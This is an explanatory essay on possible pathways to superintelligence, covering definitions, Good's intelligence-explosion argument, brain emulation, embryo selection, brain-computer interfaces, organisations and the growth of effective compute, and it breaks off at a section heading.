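# Pathways to superintelligence and how far they can be forecast

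## What a forecast of the path to superintelligence has to say

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work. Most writers on the subject mean a machine, which they call artificial superintelligence (ASI). The classic argument for expecting one is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, gave the expected event its best-known name, the singularity, in a 1983 magazine column. For a long time afterwards, the discussion stayed mostly in popular books and internet forums, which the philosopher David Chalmers regretted in *The Singularity* (2010). It has since reached the companies that build AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that many of the largest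 AI organisations have human-level AI as a concrete goal for the next decade. Their report is about what might come after it.

Most published forecasts give a date, but a forecast of the path must identify what would cause superintelligence to appear. It might come from larger AI systems alone, new methods, large groups of AI systems working together, AI that improves AI, or changes to human brains and organisations. Each of these is a *pathway*, and the specific step-by-step process that makes it work is its *mechanism*.

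### Definitions

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but sources disagree about which humans. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. The system must be commercially available and able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists forecast the year in which most of them would agree that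 such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median forecast was 2050, but the system may exist for some time before most panelists agree that it does.

For superintelligence the spread is wider still. Good's "ultraintelligent machine" has to far surpass any single human, however clever. Chalmers wants a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with an organisation: it should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The 2010 cut-off closes a loophole. Without it, the experts could win any contest by first building a superintelligence and then handing it the problem.)

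A forecast's definition of superintelligence affects which paths count as reaching it, as well as the date. Chalmers stipulates that more speed, with nothing else changed, does not count as more intelligence, so for him a human-level machine that runs a thousand times faster is still human-level. Genewein and colleagues measure what a system achieves in a given time, and they allow one ASI to consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A large enough group of fast, human-level systems might therefore meet their definition but not Chalmers's.

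Transformative AI is AI of any design whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about it in 2016 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They also separate three stages that forecasters tend to conflate. First a capability exists somewhere, then products and workplaces adopt it, and then society measurably changes. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be correct.

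In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers' forecasts depended heavily on how a milestone was worded. "High-level machine intelligence" meant AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. The researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years rather than 10.

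Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, because they take full automation to require economic take-up as well as ability. The survey's wording doesn't support this, since both descriptions concern what machines could do, not what employers have installed. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. Elsewhere in their review, Sarma and colleagues list the same 69-year gap as a framing effect, which seems the better explanation. Under either explanation, reporting only that experts expect human-level AI by 2047 omits the survey's much later date for full automation.

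### Good's argument and the four questions inside it

Good's reasoning takes up barely a paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about brains and meaning. He starts from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, and proceeds like this:

1. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
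3. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
4. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

By definition, such a machine could design better than people can, but it doesn't follow that there would be an explosion. Each new machine might improve on its maker by less than its maker improved on the one before. On any scale of ability, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on would never total more than 20. Models of self-improving AI are meant to capture whether the gains grow or shrink, which is an empirical matter.

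The argument also doesn't explain where the first ultraintelligent machine comes from, which Good addresses only in an aside. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that the same machine could be ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no calculation for this guess, which is his whole account of how to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues now devote a full report to that step.

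Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises, so a reader can see what an opponent would have to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. He gives three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. He qualifies each premise and the conclusion with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest, or a deliberate ban.

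The small phrases separate questions that people usually run together. Without them, the argument is only about *whether* superintelligence will come. "Before long", which Chalmers reads as within centuries, adds a claim about *when*. "Soon after", within decades, adds a claim about *how fast* superintelligence follows human-level AI, an interval that forecasters now call takeoff. A person can accept that superintelligence will come and reject either phrase. Human-level AI might arrive late and superintelligence follow within a year, or human-level AI might come early and superintelligence take another half century.

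The fourth question is by what mechanism superintelligence will be reached, and Chalmers commits to very little on this. He argues that human-level AI is achievable because the brain is a machine and people will in time be able to emulate it, meaning simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. This is an argument that some path exists, and it does not imply that brain emulation will produce human-level AI first.

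Public statements are seldom so careful. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes this remark and takes "event horizon" to mean the point at which a system can improve itself without human help. On that reading, Altman was claiming an outcome, a date and a mechanism together, and evidence for one would not be evidence for the other two.

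### Surer of the event than of the cause

In a column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, Vinge wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives this passage as the earliest use of *Singularity* in this sense. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI predictions, report that he thought the event more certain than the technical process that would produce it. He said the process "cannot yet be predicted" and was "not important". Later writers tend to supply a process for him. *Will AI kill us all* quotes the column and goes straight on to recursive self-improvement, Good's idea of a loop in which AI speeds up AI research and so yields better AI.

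A forecaster can, without contradiction, be more confident that superintelligence will arrive than about how it will arrive. Suppose that four routes each have a 30% chance of working, independently of one another. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Vinge listed four routes in *The coming technological Singularity* (1993) and took their number as a further reason for confidence. But the calculation assumes that the routes are independent, and by his own account three of the four depended in large part on better computer hardware. If the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the 76% falls towards 30%, and nobody can tell how far without looking at the mechanisms.

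A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive also needs a mechanism. When Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would come within thirty years, he based the figure largely on the steady improvement of hardware. His timetable therefore depended on a process that had been unimportant to the event itself.

Good predicted the process better than the date. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and nobody did. But he also guessed that the machine would use a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, that it would handle ordinary language well, and that it would learn partly by positive and negative reinforcement. Apart from the miniature radio transmitters he imagined linking the artificial neurons, this describes the leading AI systems sixty years later fairly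 well. It is still unknown whether such systems will lead to superintelligence. Good limited his guess to the first ultraintelligent machines. They would design the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

A forecast that superintelligence will arrive, without saying how, is almost impossible to check before the event, because if one method fails another might still work, and a delay only changes the expected date. A forecast that specifies a mechanism can be checked much sooner, because it implies that some inputs matter and others don't, and that particular things should happen along the way. It also helps people identify what could slow progress. A shortage of computer chips, for example, would hold back larger AI systems but do little to slow the biological enhancement of human brains. It is harder to say how much of a mechanism anyone can know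 in advance, and Vinge's doubts about this may prove justified even if he was wrong to be indifferent to which mechanism it is.

### Training, running and effective compute

Most current claims about mechanism involve *compute*, the processing power and hardware used to train and run models. During *training*, a program adjusts a vast number of settings inside the model until it does well on large quantities of text, images or practice problems. *Running* the model, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training takes a large, concentrated effort, but afterwards the model's owner can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, which is not possible with a trained person.

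*Algorithmic efficiency* concerns how much compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2012 a system called AlexNet achieved a celebrated score at recognising pictures in a collection called ImageNet. Developers can now match that score with a small fraction of the compute AlexNet used. According to Genewein and colleagues, such savings have come largely from an accumulation of many incremental changes, and much less from a few breakthroughs.

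*Effective compute* is the quantity of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles its stock of chips and in the same year finds methods that need only a third of the computation for the same result, its effective compute grows by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6, as if it had six times its original chips and still used the old methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year through better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms.

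Effective compute measures inputs, so calculating a tenfold increase doesn't establish how much ability it will add. The owner of the compute also has to decide whether to use the increase to train a bigger model, run more copies, or let one copy work longer on a hard problem. Those choices contribute to different pathways, so two forecasters who predict the same growth in effective compute can still disagree about the route.

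### Where AI stands in December 2026

No one has yet built a system that meets the definitions of superintelligence given above, but AI now does work that would establish a human specialist's reputation. AI systems have proved finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, meaning that solutions to these equations of fluid flow can break down, and have produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. In software, AI has translated Bun, a codebase of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It has also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues, who collect these cases, consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. AI also already helps to develop AI. Sarma and colleagues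 note that in February 2026 OpenAI described a new model as "instrumental in creating itself". Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters (people with strong records on earlier forecasting questions) on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel raised their expectations of AI's impact.

### The order of work

A forecaster should first state which definition of superintelligence the forecast uses and which of the four questions it answers. The next step is to list the candidate pathways before judging any of them, because leaving one out accidentally gives it a probability of zero. The forecaster then traces how each pathway would work and looks for its bottleneck, the input or condition that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. Where AI speeds up AI research, progress on one pathway speeds up progress on the others, and the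 forecaster needs to model that feedback separately.

All of this assumes certain social conditions, such as continued funding and the absence of a ban, and the forecaster has to check those assumptions. The forecaster also has to consider reflexivity, the effect of a forecast on the events it forecasts, because governments and companies read forecasts and act on them. The next question is how much anyone can know about a future breakthrough before making it. The last step is to assign provisional weights to the pathways. Genewein and colleagues advise using several quantitative models at once, tracking a few key indicators, and revising often.

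## Listing the candidate pathways: brains, networks and machines

Vinge listed four pathways in 1993. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks might do so together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find a way to improve the human intellect directly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave five paths in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* and *SRG 4*, from an online study guide to the book, summarise his case for each.

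The lists overlap considerably. Bostrom's one new entry is emulation, and his networks include organisations of people without computers, which Vinge's did not. They disagreed more about which routes were easy. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because the human brain already embodies solutions to the hardest problems. Bostrom doubted that interfaces would produce superintelligence at all, and he expected most of the routes to lead eventually to machine superintelligence.

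### Whole brain emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford, separate emulation from mere simulation with a small piece of mathematics. A brain has a state x, which changes from moment to moment under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O through a second rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance, whereas an emulation has to follow f itself, apart from a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report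 that there was none.

The roadmap divides the work into three steps:

1. *Scanning.* Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into sections and image every section finely enough to see the thinnest nerve fibres. The workshop's consensus was a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. *Translation.* Software corrects the distortions in the images, traces each cell from section to section, identifies the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the cell types, and estimates how strongly each part acts on the others. The result is a database of the whole brain.
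3. *Simulation.* A computer runs the database as a working model, connected to a simulated body and, usually, a simulated environment.

Brain emulation requires only a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part responds to its neighbours, not an understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. It could therefore succeed even if AI researchers never worked out how to design a general intelligence themselves.

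Emulation is feasible only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer processes can be summarised without changing what the brain does. For example, a simple formula might stand in for all the chemistry of a synapse. They list eleven candidate levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. Most people at the workshop guessed that the right level lay between the fourth, networks of spiking neurons, and the sixth, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

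Most recent progress concerns the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium completed a *connectome*, or full wiring diagram, of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million connections. Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes (Mineault 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The map did not include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* added the cord, and Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped the whole central nervous system of a male.

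A connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled the fly brain without this missing information. They gave every neuron identical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. The model could still predict which neurons respond to particular stimuli, and it identified the pathways behind feeding and grooming. So the wiring alone carries a good deal of information about function, at least in an animal whose brain varies little between individuals.

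In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to a virtual fly body, and its chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly". In the company's video, the fly walks to some food, stops to clean itself, and eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, a few output neurons send commands to the body, the body moves, and the cycle repeats every 15 milliseconds. But the commands amount to "go forward" or "groom", and they go to controllers already trained to move like a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that replacing the brain model with a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video.

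Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed how serious this objection is. They took the connectome of a nematode worm, which has no legs, and trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements in a virtual fly. The fly walked very realistically. Lifelike movement is therefore almost no evidence that a brain model is faithful, because the trained network can produce all of it.

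Activity inside the model is better evidence than the video because it is harder to fake. In November 2026 a team from the Janelia research campus in Virginia described a digital fly with each of 96 leg muscles linked to the motor neurons that contract it. When they prompted it to walk left or right, neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to the one in living flies. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, a news article about the work, that activating those neurons artificially made the walking fly turn. This evidence covers only one behaviour.

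A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues report that mapping a brain's connections cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm connectome and costs roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects that the cost will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would cut the total to $86 billion. Most of the expense has been human labour. A 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate, cited in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, put the imaging of a mouse brain at $200–300 million and the human proofreading at $7–21 billion.

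More money would not remove every obstacle to emulating a brain. No one has recorded every spike from even 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so researchers have little data to check a model against. Current models also leave out learning. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment, describes them as frozen because their connections keep fixed strengths, so an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To model learning, researchers would have to know how synapses change over hours and days, but imaging synapses in enough detail destroys the tissue, so it can be done only once. Even the worm, whose wiring has been public for nearly four decades, has not been emulated faithfully.

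Schons roughly guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation will come in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The human date could be off by 20 to 50 years, and both dates depend on first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons. In an older statistical model, Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), emulation has a significant chance of succeeding before 2064 if it is feasible at all.

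Even then the result would be a human-level mind, and reaching superintelligence would take a further step. The owners could run the emulation faster, copy it, or try to edit it. Speed alone gives what Vinge called weak superhumanity. He doubted that it was worth much, because a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand subjective years might never arrive at one human insight. Many fast copies could still meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, but they would be expensive to run. The 2026 assessment estimates that one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at most five times faster than a person, so an hour's worth of human thought would cost at least $4,000.

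### Choosing embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos, and a clinic can read the DNA of each before the parents decide which to implant. If a statistical predictor can estimate future intelligence from DNA, the parents can pick the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated how much this could raise intelligence.

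The expected gain over a random choice is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among one couple's embryos, multiplied by how many standard deviations above average the best of n draws from a bell curve typically falls. This multiplier is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, so choosing the best of ten gains 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. Choosing the best of a hundred gains about 19, only about seven points more for ten times as many embryos.

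The assumption of 7.5 points is generous. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, and siblings differ in only about half of the relevant genetic variation. If a predictor explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, its scores therefore vary among siblings with a standard deviation of about 15 × √(R²/2). Reaching 7.5 requires an R² of one half, roughly the share that one study estimated all common genetic variants together explain in adults. Predictors in 2014 explained 1 or 2%. At 2%, the best of ten embryos gains a little over two points, and a predictor that explained 10% would gain about five. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an analysis based on data from 2016–17, put the ceiling for this kind of prediction at nine points for the best of ten, based on an estimate that common variants explain a third of the variance. The main limit is data, and Stephen Hsu, who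 has written widely on the genetics of intelligence, guessed that it would take around a million people's genomes and test scores to work out properly how genes relate to intelligence.

None of these gains takes a child outside the existing human range, so one round of selection cannot produce a superintelligence under any of the usual definitions. Bostrom's stronger version, *iterated embryo selection*, involves many rounds of selection before any child is born. He thought such genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member was cleverer than anyone who has ever lived. That would satisfy a definition like Good's, though hardly one like Genewein and colleagues'.

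A commenter on *SRG 4* rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines, so that an ultraintelligent person could design even better people, and so on to an intelligence explosion. The logic is no worse than in the original, but each round of improvement takes about 25 years because children have to grow up and become scientists. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years.

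### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity from neurons, or stimulates them, and passes signals between the brain and a computer. In principle, an implant could give its user perfect recall or instant arithmetic. Bostrom had three doubts about this approach. Surgery inside the skull carries serious health risks, which a healthy person has little reason to accept. The eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain well, so an implant would have to be enough better to justify the operation. And the brain is probably limited by how fast it can make sense of information, in which case a faster connection would not help much.

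Vinge's figures tend to support the second doubt. He suggested tapping the optic nerve, which could carry about a megabit a second, but the eye already uses that route. He called adding new high-bandwidth connections "vastly more intractable". His most hopeful idea was to have electrodes in place while an embryo's brain was still forming around them, and he proposed trying this on animals first.

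Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another looks even harder, because each brain stores concepts in its own way. Computers can exchange files because they share a format, but brains would need something to translate between them, and language already does that.

In people, implants have relieved the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, allowed paralysed patients to communicate, and moved robot arms. These implants greatly help patients, but they restore abilities that most people already have. Better results of the same kind would be weak evidence that an implant can take a healthy mind beyond the human range, which is the result forecasters of superintelligence should watch for.

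### Networks and organisations

Groups of people can solve problems that no member could solve alone. One reason is division of labour, since nobody has time to master every field. Another is that groups can combine what their members know. If a hundred people estimate a quantity, each is typically off by 10 units, and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel and the average is typically off by only 1. If a fifth of the variance comes from a mistake they all share, the average is off by about 4.6, and adding people cannot bring it below about 4.5. A larger group is more intelligent only to the extent that its members know different things and can combine what they know.

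In Bostrom's account, this pathway works by improving those arrangements through better communication, incentives that reward members for doing what the group needs, less bureaucratic failure, and better ways of pooling information. Writing, printing, money and the modern company have all done this in the past. Central direction isn't essential. *Hive and Distributed Mind* opens with the ant colony, which builds and forages with no ant knowing the overall plan.

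Vinge wanted computer scientists to treat a group as a "combination organism" and write something like rules of order for it, so that members could contribute their expertise with less interference from their egos. He also thought that people greatly underestimated the internet, and that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks in any written intelligence test of the time.

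Whether an organisation could count as superintelligent depends heavily on the definition. A large research institute already outperforms any single person in many fields, so it comes fairly close to Good's standard. To meet Genewein and colleagues' definition, it would have to be much better than the best organisations imaginable with 2010 technology.

In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader argued that organisations probably can't become much more intelligent than they are. Another replied that a team of humans using steadily better AI has no upper limit. This drew the obvious answer that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI, which seems right about the mechanism. If the people in a mixed group stay much the same while the software improves every few months, the gains come from the software, and a forecaster should count those gains under AI, where groups made up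 entirely of AI systems also belong. *Cognition spaces* (2026) treats human–AI collectives as a distinct and largely unexplored form of cognition, alongside cells and brains. This classification is useful, but it gives no reason to expect the human part to remain important.

### AI modelled loosely on the brain

*Neuromorphic* AI falls between emulation and AI designed from scratch, borrowing some of the brain's principles without copying any particular brain. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom listed some principles researchers already knew: the brain is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He thought that with a few more such principles, somebody might be able to build a working system without getting the biological details right.

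He set this beside two other ways of building AI. One was a mathematical approach from first principles, which he preferred because the builders would have to understand what they were doing. The other was brute computational force, such as using vast amounts of hardware to search for a mind by simulated evolution. The leading systems of 2026 draw on more than one of these approaches. They are neural networks that learn partly by reinforcement, which makes them loosely brain-like, and they depend on enormous amounts of computation. Bostrom had listed the main ingredients separately, and a forecaster who treated his categories as mutually exclusive would have missed the combination.

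Neuromorphic AI also complicates any attempt to reach emulation first. Researchers learn more about how brains work as they get better at scanning and modelling them, and AI developers can use partial knowledge of the brain long before anyone can use a partial emulation. Bostrom therefore expected work on emulation to lead to neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude copy of a human mind. *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of the study guide, notes that he saw this as a reason not to promote emulation, because he considered neuromorphic AI the more dangerous of the two.

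Brain research has so far contributed only modestly to AI. In a report on a virtual network modelled on the fly's brain, Michigan Public (2024) reported the hope that engineers might borrow the fly's strategies to build AI that uses less power, since a fly can walk, fly, mate and avoid predators with around 100,000 neurons. AI has contributed more to brain research. AI programs trace the neurons in the microscope images, which is a main reason the cost per neuron has fallen so much. AI also trains the controllers that move the virtual bodies.

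Further progress in AI should therefore bring emulation closer, but the laboratory work would still take time. The 2026 assessment predicts that advanced AI will make proofreading almost free, but researchers would still have to grow neurons for experiments (one to three months for each batch), test the method on mice, and then prepare and scan a human brain. If AGI arrived tomorrow, emulation would probably take another year or more, so on that timetable it would come too late to be the route to AI.

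Emulation might still surprise people. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared it to picking the lock on a store of advanced technology, where small improvements in the tools yield nothing until the door opens and everything inside becomes available at once. How sudden it would be depends on which of the three steps comes last. If computing power comes last, slow and expensive emulations would give some warning. If the scans and computers are already available when somebody finds the right model of the neuron, there might be very little warning.

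### How much does a longer list add?

Bostrom, like Vinge, took the number of paths as a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed. This argument is weaker if the paths share a point of failure, just as a crowd's estimate is less accurate if its members share a mistake. Suppose four paths all depend on one condition that has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, each path has an independent 60% chance of working, so each has a 30% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%, compared with 76% if the paths were fully independent. Adding more paths that depend on the same condition cannot raise the total above 50%.

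In 1993 the obvious shared condition was sufficient hardware, and Vinge described how it might not be met. A minority at a workshop the year before had conjectured that a single neuron computes far more than people generally believe, so computers might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would level off before any machine reached superhuman intelligence. That would rule out emulation as well as AI, but not embryo selection, so that route matters more to the argument than its small gains suggest.

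Hardware matters less to brain emulation now, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data as the main barrier. This makes the routes somewhat more independent than Vinge's were. They still share other conditions, including the general ones that Chalmers called defeaters, such as a nuclear war, which would end all of this research. If most routes lead to superintelligence only through machines, as Bostrom expected, they also share their last stage. One reader of *SRG 4* concluded that there are not really many paths and that they are not independent.

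The value of an additional pathway depends on why AI might fail. If AI stalls because nobody can discover how to design a general intelligence, emulation remains open, since it copies a design that already works. If AI stalls because governments ban it, emulation and human enhancement might continue under different rules. If it stalls because minds need far more computation than anyone can supply, emulation stalls too. A forecaster should therefore ask whether each pathway would remain open if AI failed for a given reason. The answer hardly matters for forecasts about the next ten or twenty years, because none of the alternatives is likely to be ready by then.

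### Why attention moved to AI

Specialists already disagreed about emulation when Bostrom was writing. He and Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, letting them choose more than one. Whole brain emulation was chosen by 46% of the group surveyed at conferences on artificial general intelligence, but by nobody in the group drawn from the hundred most-cited authors in AI.

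The gap in resources has since become very large. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, while AI attracts hundreds of billions of dollars. AI drew this money because it produces results quickly. Its developers can change a program and test it the same day, while neuroscientists have to wait for cells to grow and geneticists have to wait for children to grow. AI systems also earn money long before they match humans at everything, whereas a partial emulation has few customers. The 2026 assessment finds essentially no overlap between the expected dates for AGI and for human emulation, and concludes that emulations would probably never compete with AI on price.

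Emulation looks distant partly because so few people work on it, which in turn discourages others from starting. According to the same assessment, spending as much on emulation as on AI would bring it meaningfully closer. But spending on that scale is unlikely before AGI, and a forecast has to be based on the research programmes that exist.

### The case for enhancing people first

Bostrom thought the most attractive path to machine superintelligence might be an indirect one that began by improving human beings through genetic engineering and better institutions. He expected enhanced people to make faster progress in computer science and so bring machine superintelligence sooner, though he didn't expect them to keep up with the machines. He argued that enhancement would be worthwhile even if the transition came sooner, because more competent people would manage it better.

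It depends on enhancement improving judgement at least as much as it improves the ability to invent dangerous things, and nothing in the genetics guarantees that. Vinge had a different worry. He wrote that intelligence amplification for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might turn out to be kinder.

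People have made a similar case for emulations, arguing that they would inherit human values and that researchers would understand their abilities better than those of an alien machine. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom's own assessment was mixed. Human nature may not be a good template, a copy might be economically useful without being accurate enough to preserve the original's values, and a world of emulations would probably still go through a second transition when somebody built AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers the safety case weak and finds most of the value in one narrow scenario, where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature.

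Timing is a problem for every version of the proposal. A child born in 2027 from the best of ten embryos will be 25 in 2052. If AGI arrives within twenty years, as expected in the 2026 assessment, the transition that the child was supposed to oversee will already have begun by then.

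## Tracing the pathways beyond human-level AI: more compute, new methods, many systems

The biological routes look too slow to compete with AI. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways by which AI that has reached human level could go far beyond it. Developers could keep adding compute and data and building larger models. They could find new methods. Many human-level systems could form groups far more capable than any member. Or AI could speed up AI research and so improve itself, a feedback loop that needs to be modeled separately.

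Researchers can pursue these pathways at the same time, and progress on one can help another. For instance, a cheaper way of running models makes larger groups of them affordable. New methods and scaling can also substitute for each other, because researchers will look harder for new methods if scaling stalls. Disappointing results from scaling should therefore lower a forecaster's confidence in superintelligence less than their confidence in scaling.

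Scaling is the only one of the four with a long enough record for anyone to fit a forecasting model to it.

### How fast effective compute grows

The estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year comes from three factors. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation each year, a trend that has lasted six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for the past decade. And better algorithms have made each unit of computation go about three times as far each year. Multiplied together, they give:

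1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10. Small differences in the yearly rate become very large ones over a decade:

| Assumption | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue, rounded down | 10 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| The same, without rounding | 11.25 | 180,000 | 32 billion |
| Algorithms improve sixfold a year | 22.5 | 5.8 million | 33 trillion |
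| Spending stops growing, rounded down | 4 | 1,024 | 1 million |

The sixfold figure in the third row is a recent estimate for modern AI models. Replacing 3 with 6 multiplies the ten-year total by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, so this one uncertain input can make a forecast of effective compute in 2036 wrong by that factor.

If effective compute grew ten billion times, the owners of today's hardware could replace each running copy of an AI system with more copies than there are people. But unless AI itself makes the economy grow explosively, hardware spending, which is growing 2.5 times a year, has to slow its growth well before 2036. If the industry spends $300 billion on hardware this year, five years of such growth would bring spending to about $29 trillion a year, roughly the size of the US economy, and ten years would bring it to more than twenty times what the whole world now produces.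 If spending grows at this rate for five years and then stays flat, effective compute grows 100,000 times in the first five years and 1,024 times in the next five, or about 100 million times in total.

In the last row of the table, companies keep buying hardware but stop raising their budgets. Growth is then 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest companies can afford now, even if models never became more capable. This assumes that algorithms would improve as quickly as before, even though researchers' budgets for experiments would no longer grow each year.

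Hardware can also perform below its specifications. As models grow, chips spend more of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Doubling the number of chips then yields less than double the useful computation, unless engineers also find faster ways to connect them.

### Why ten times the compute need not give ten times the ability

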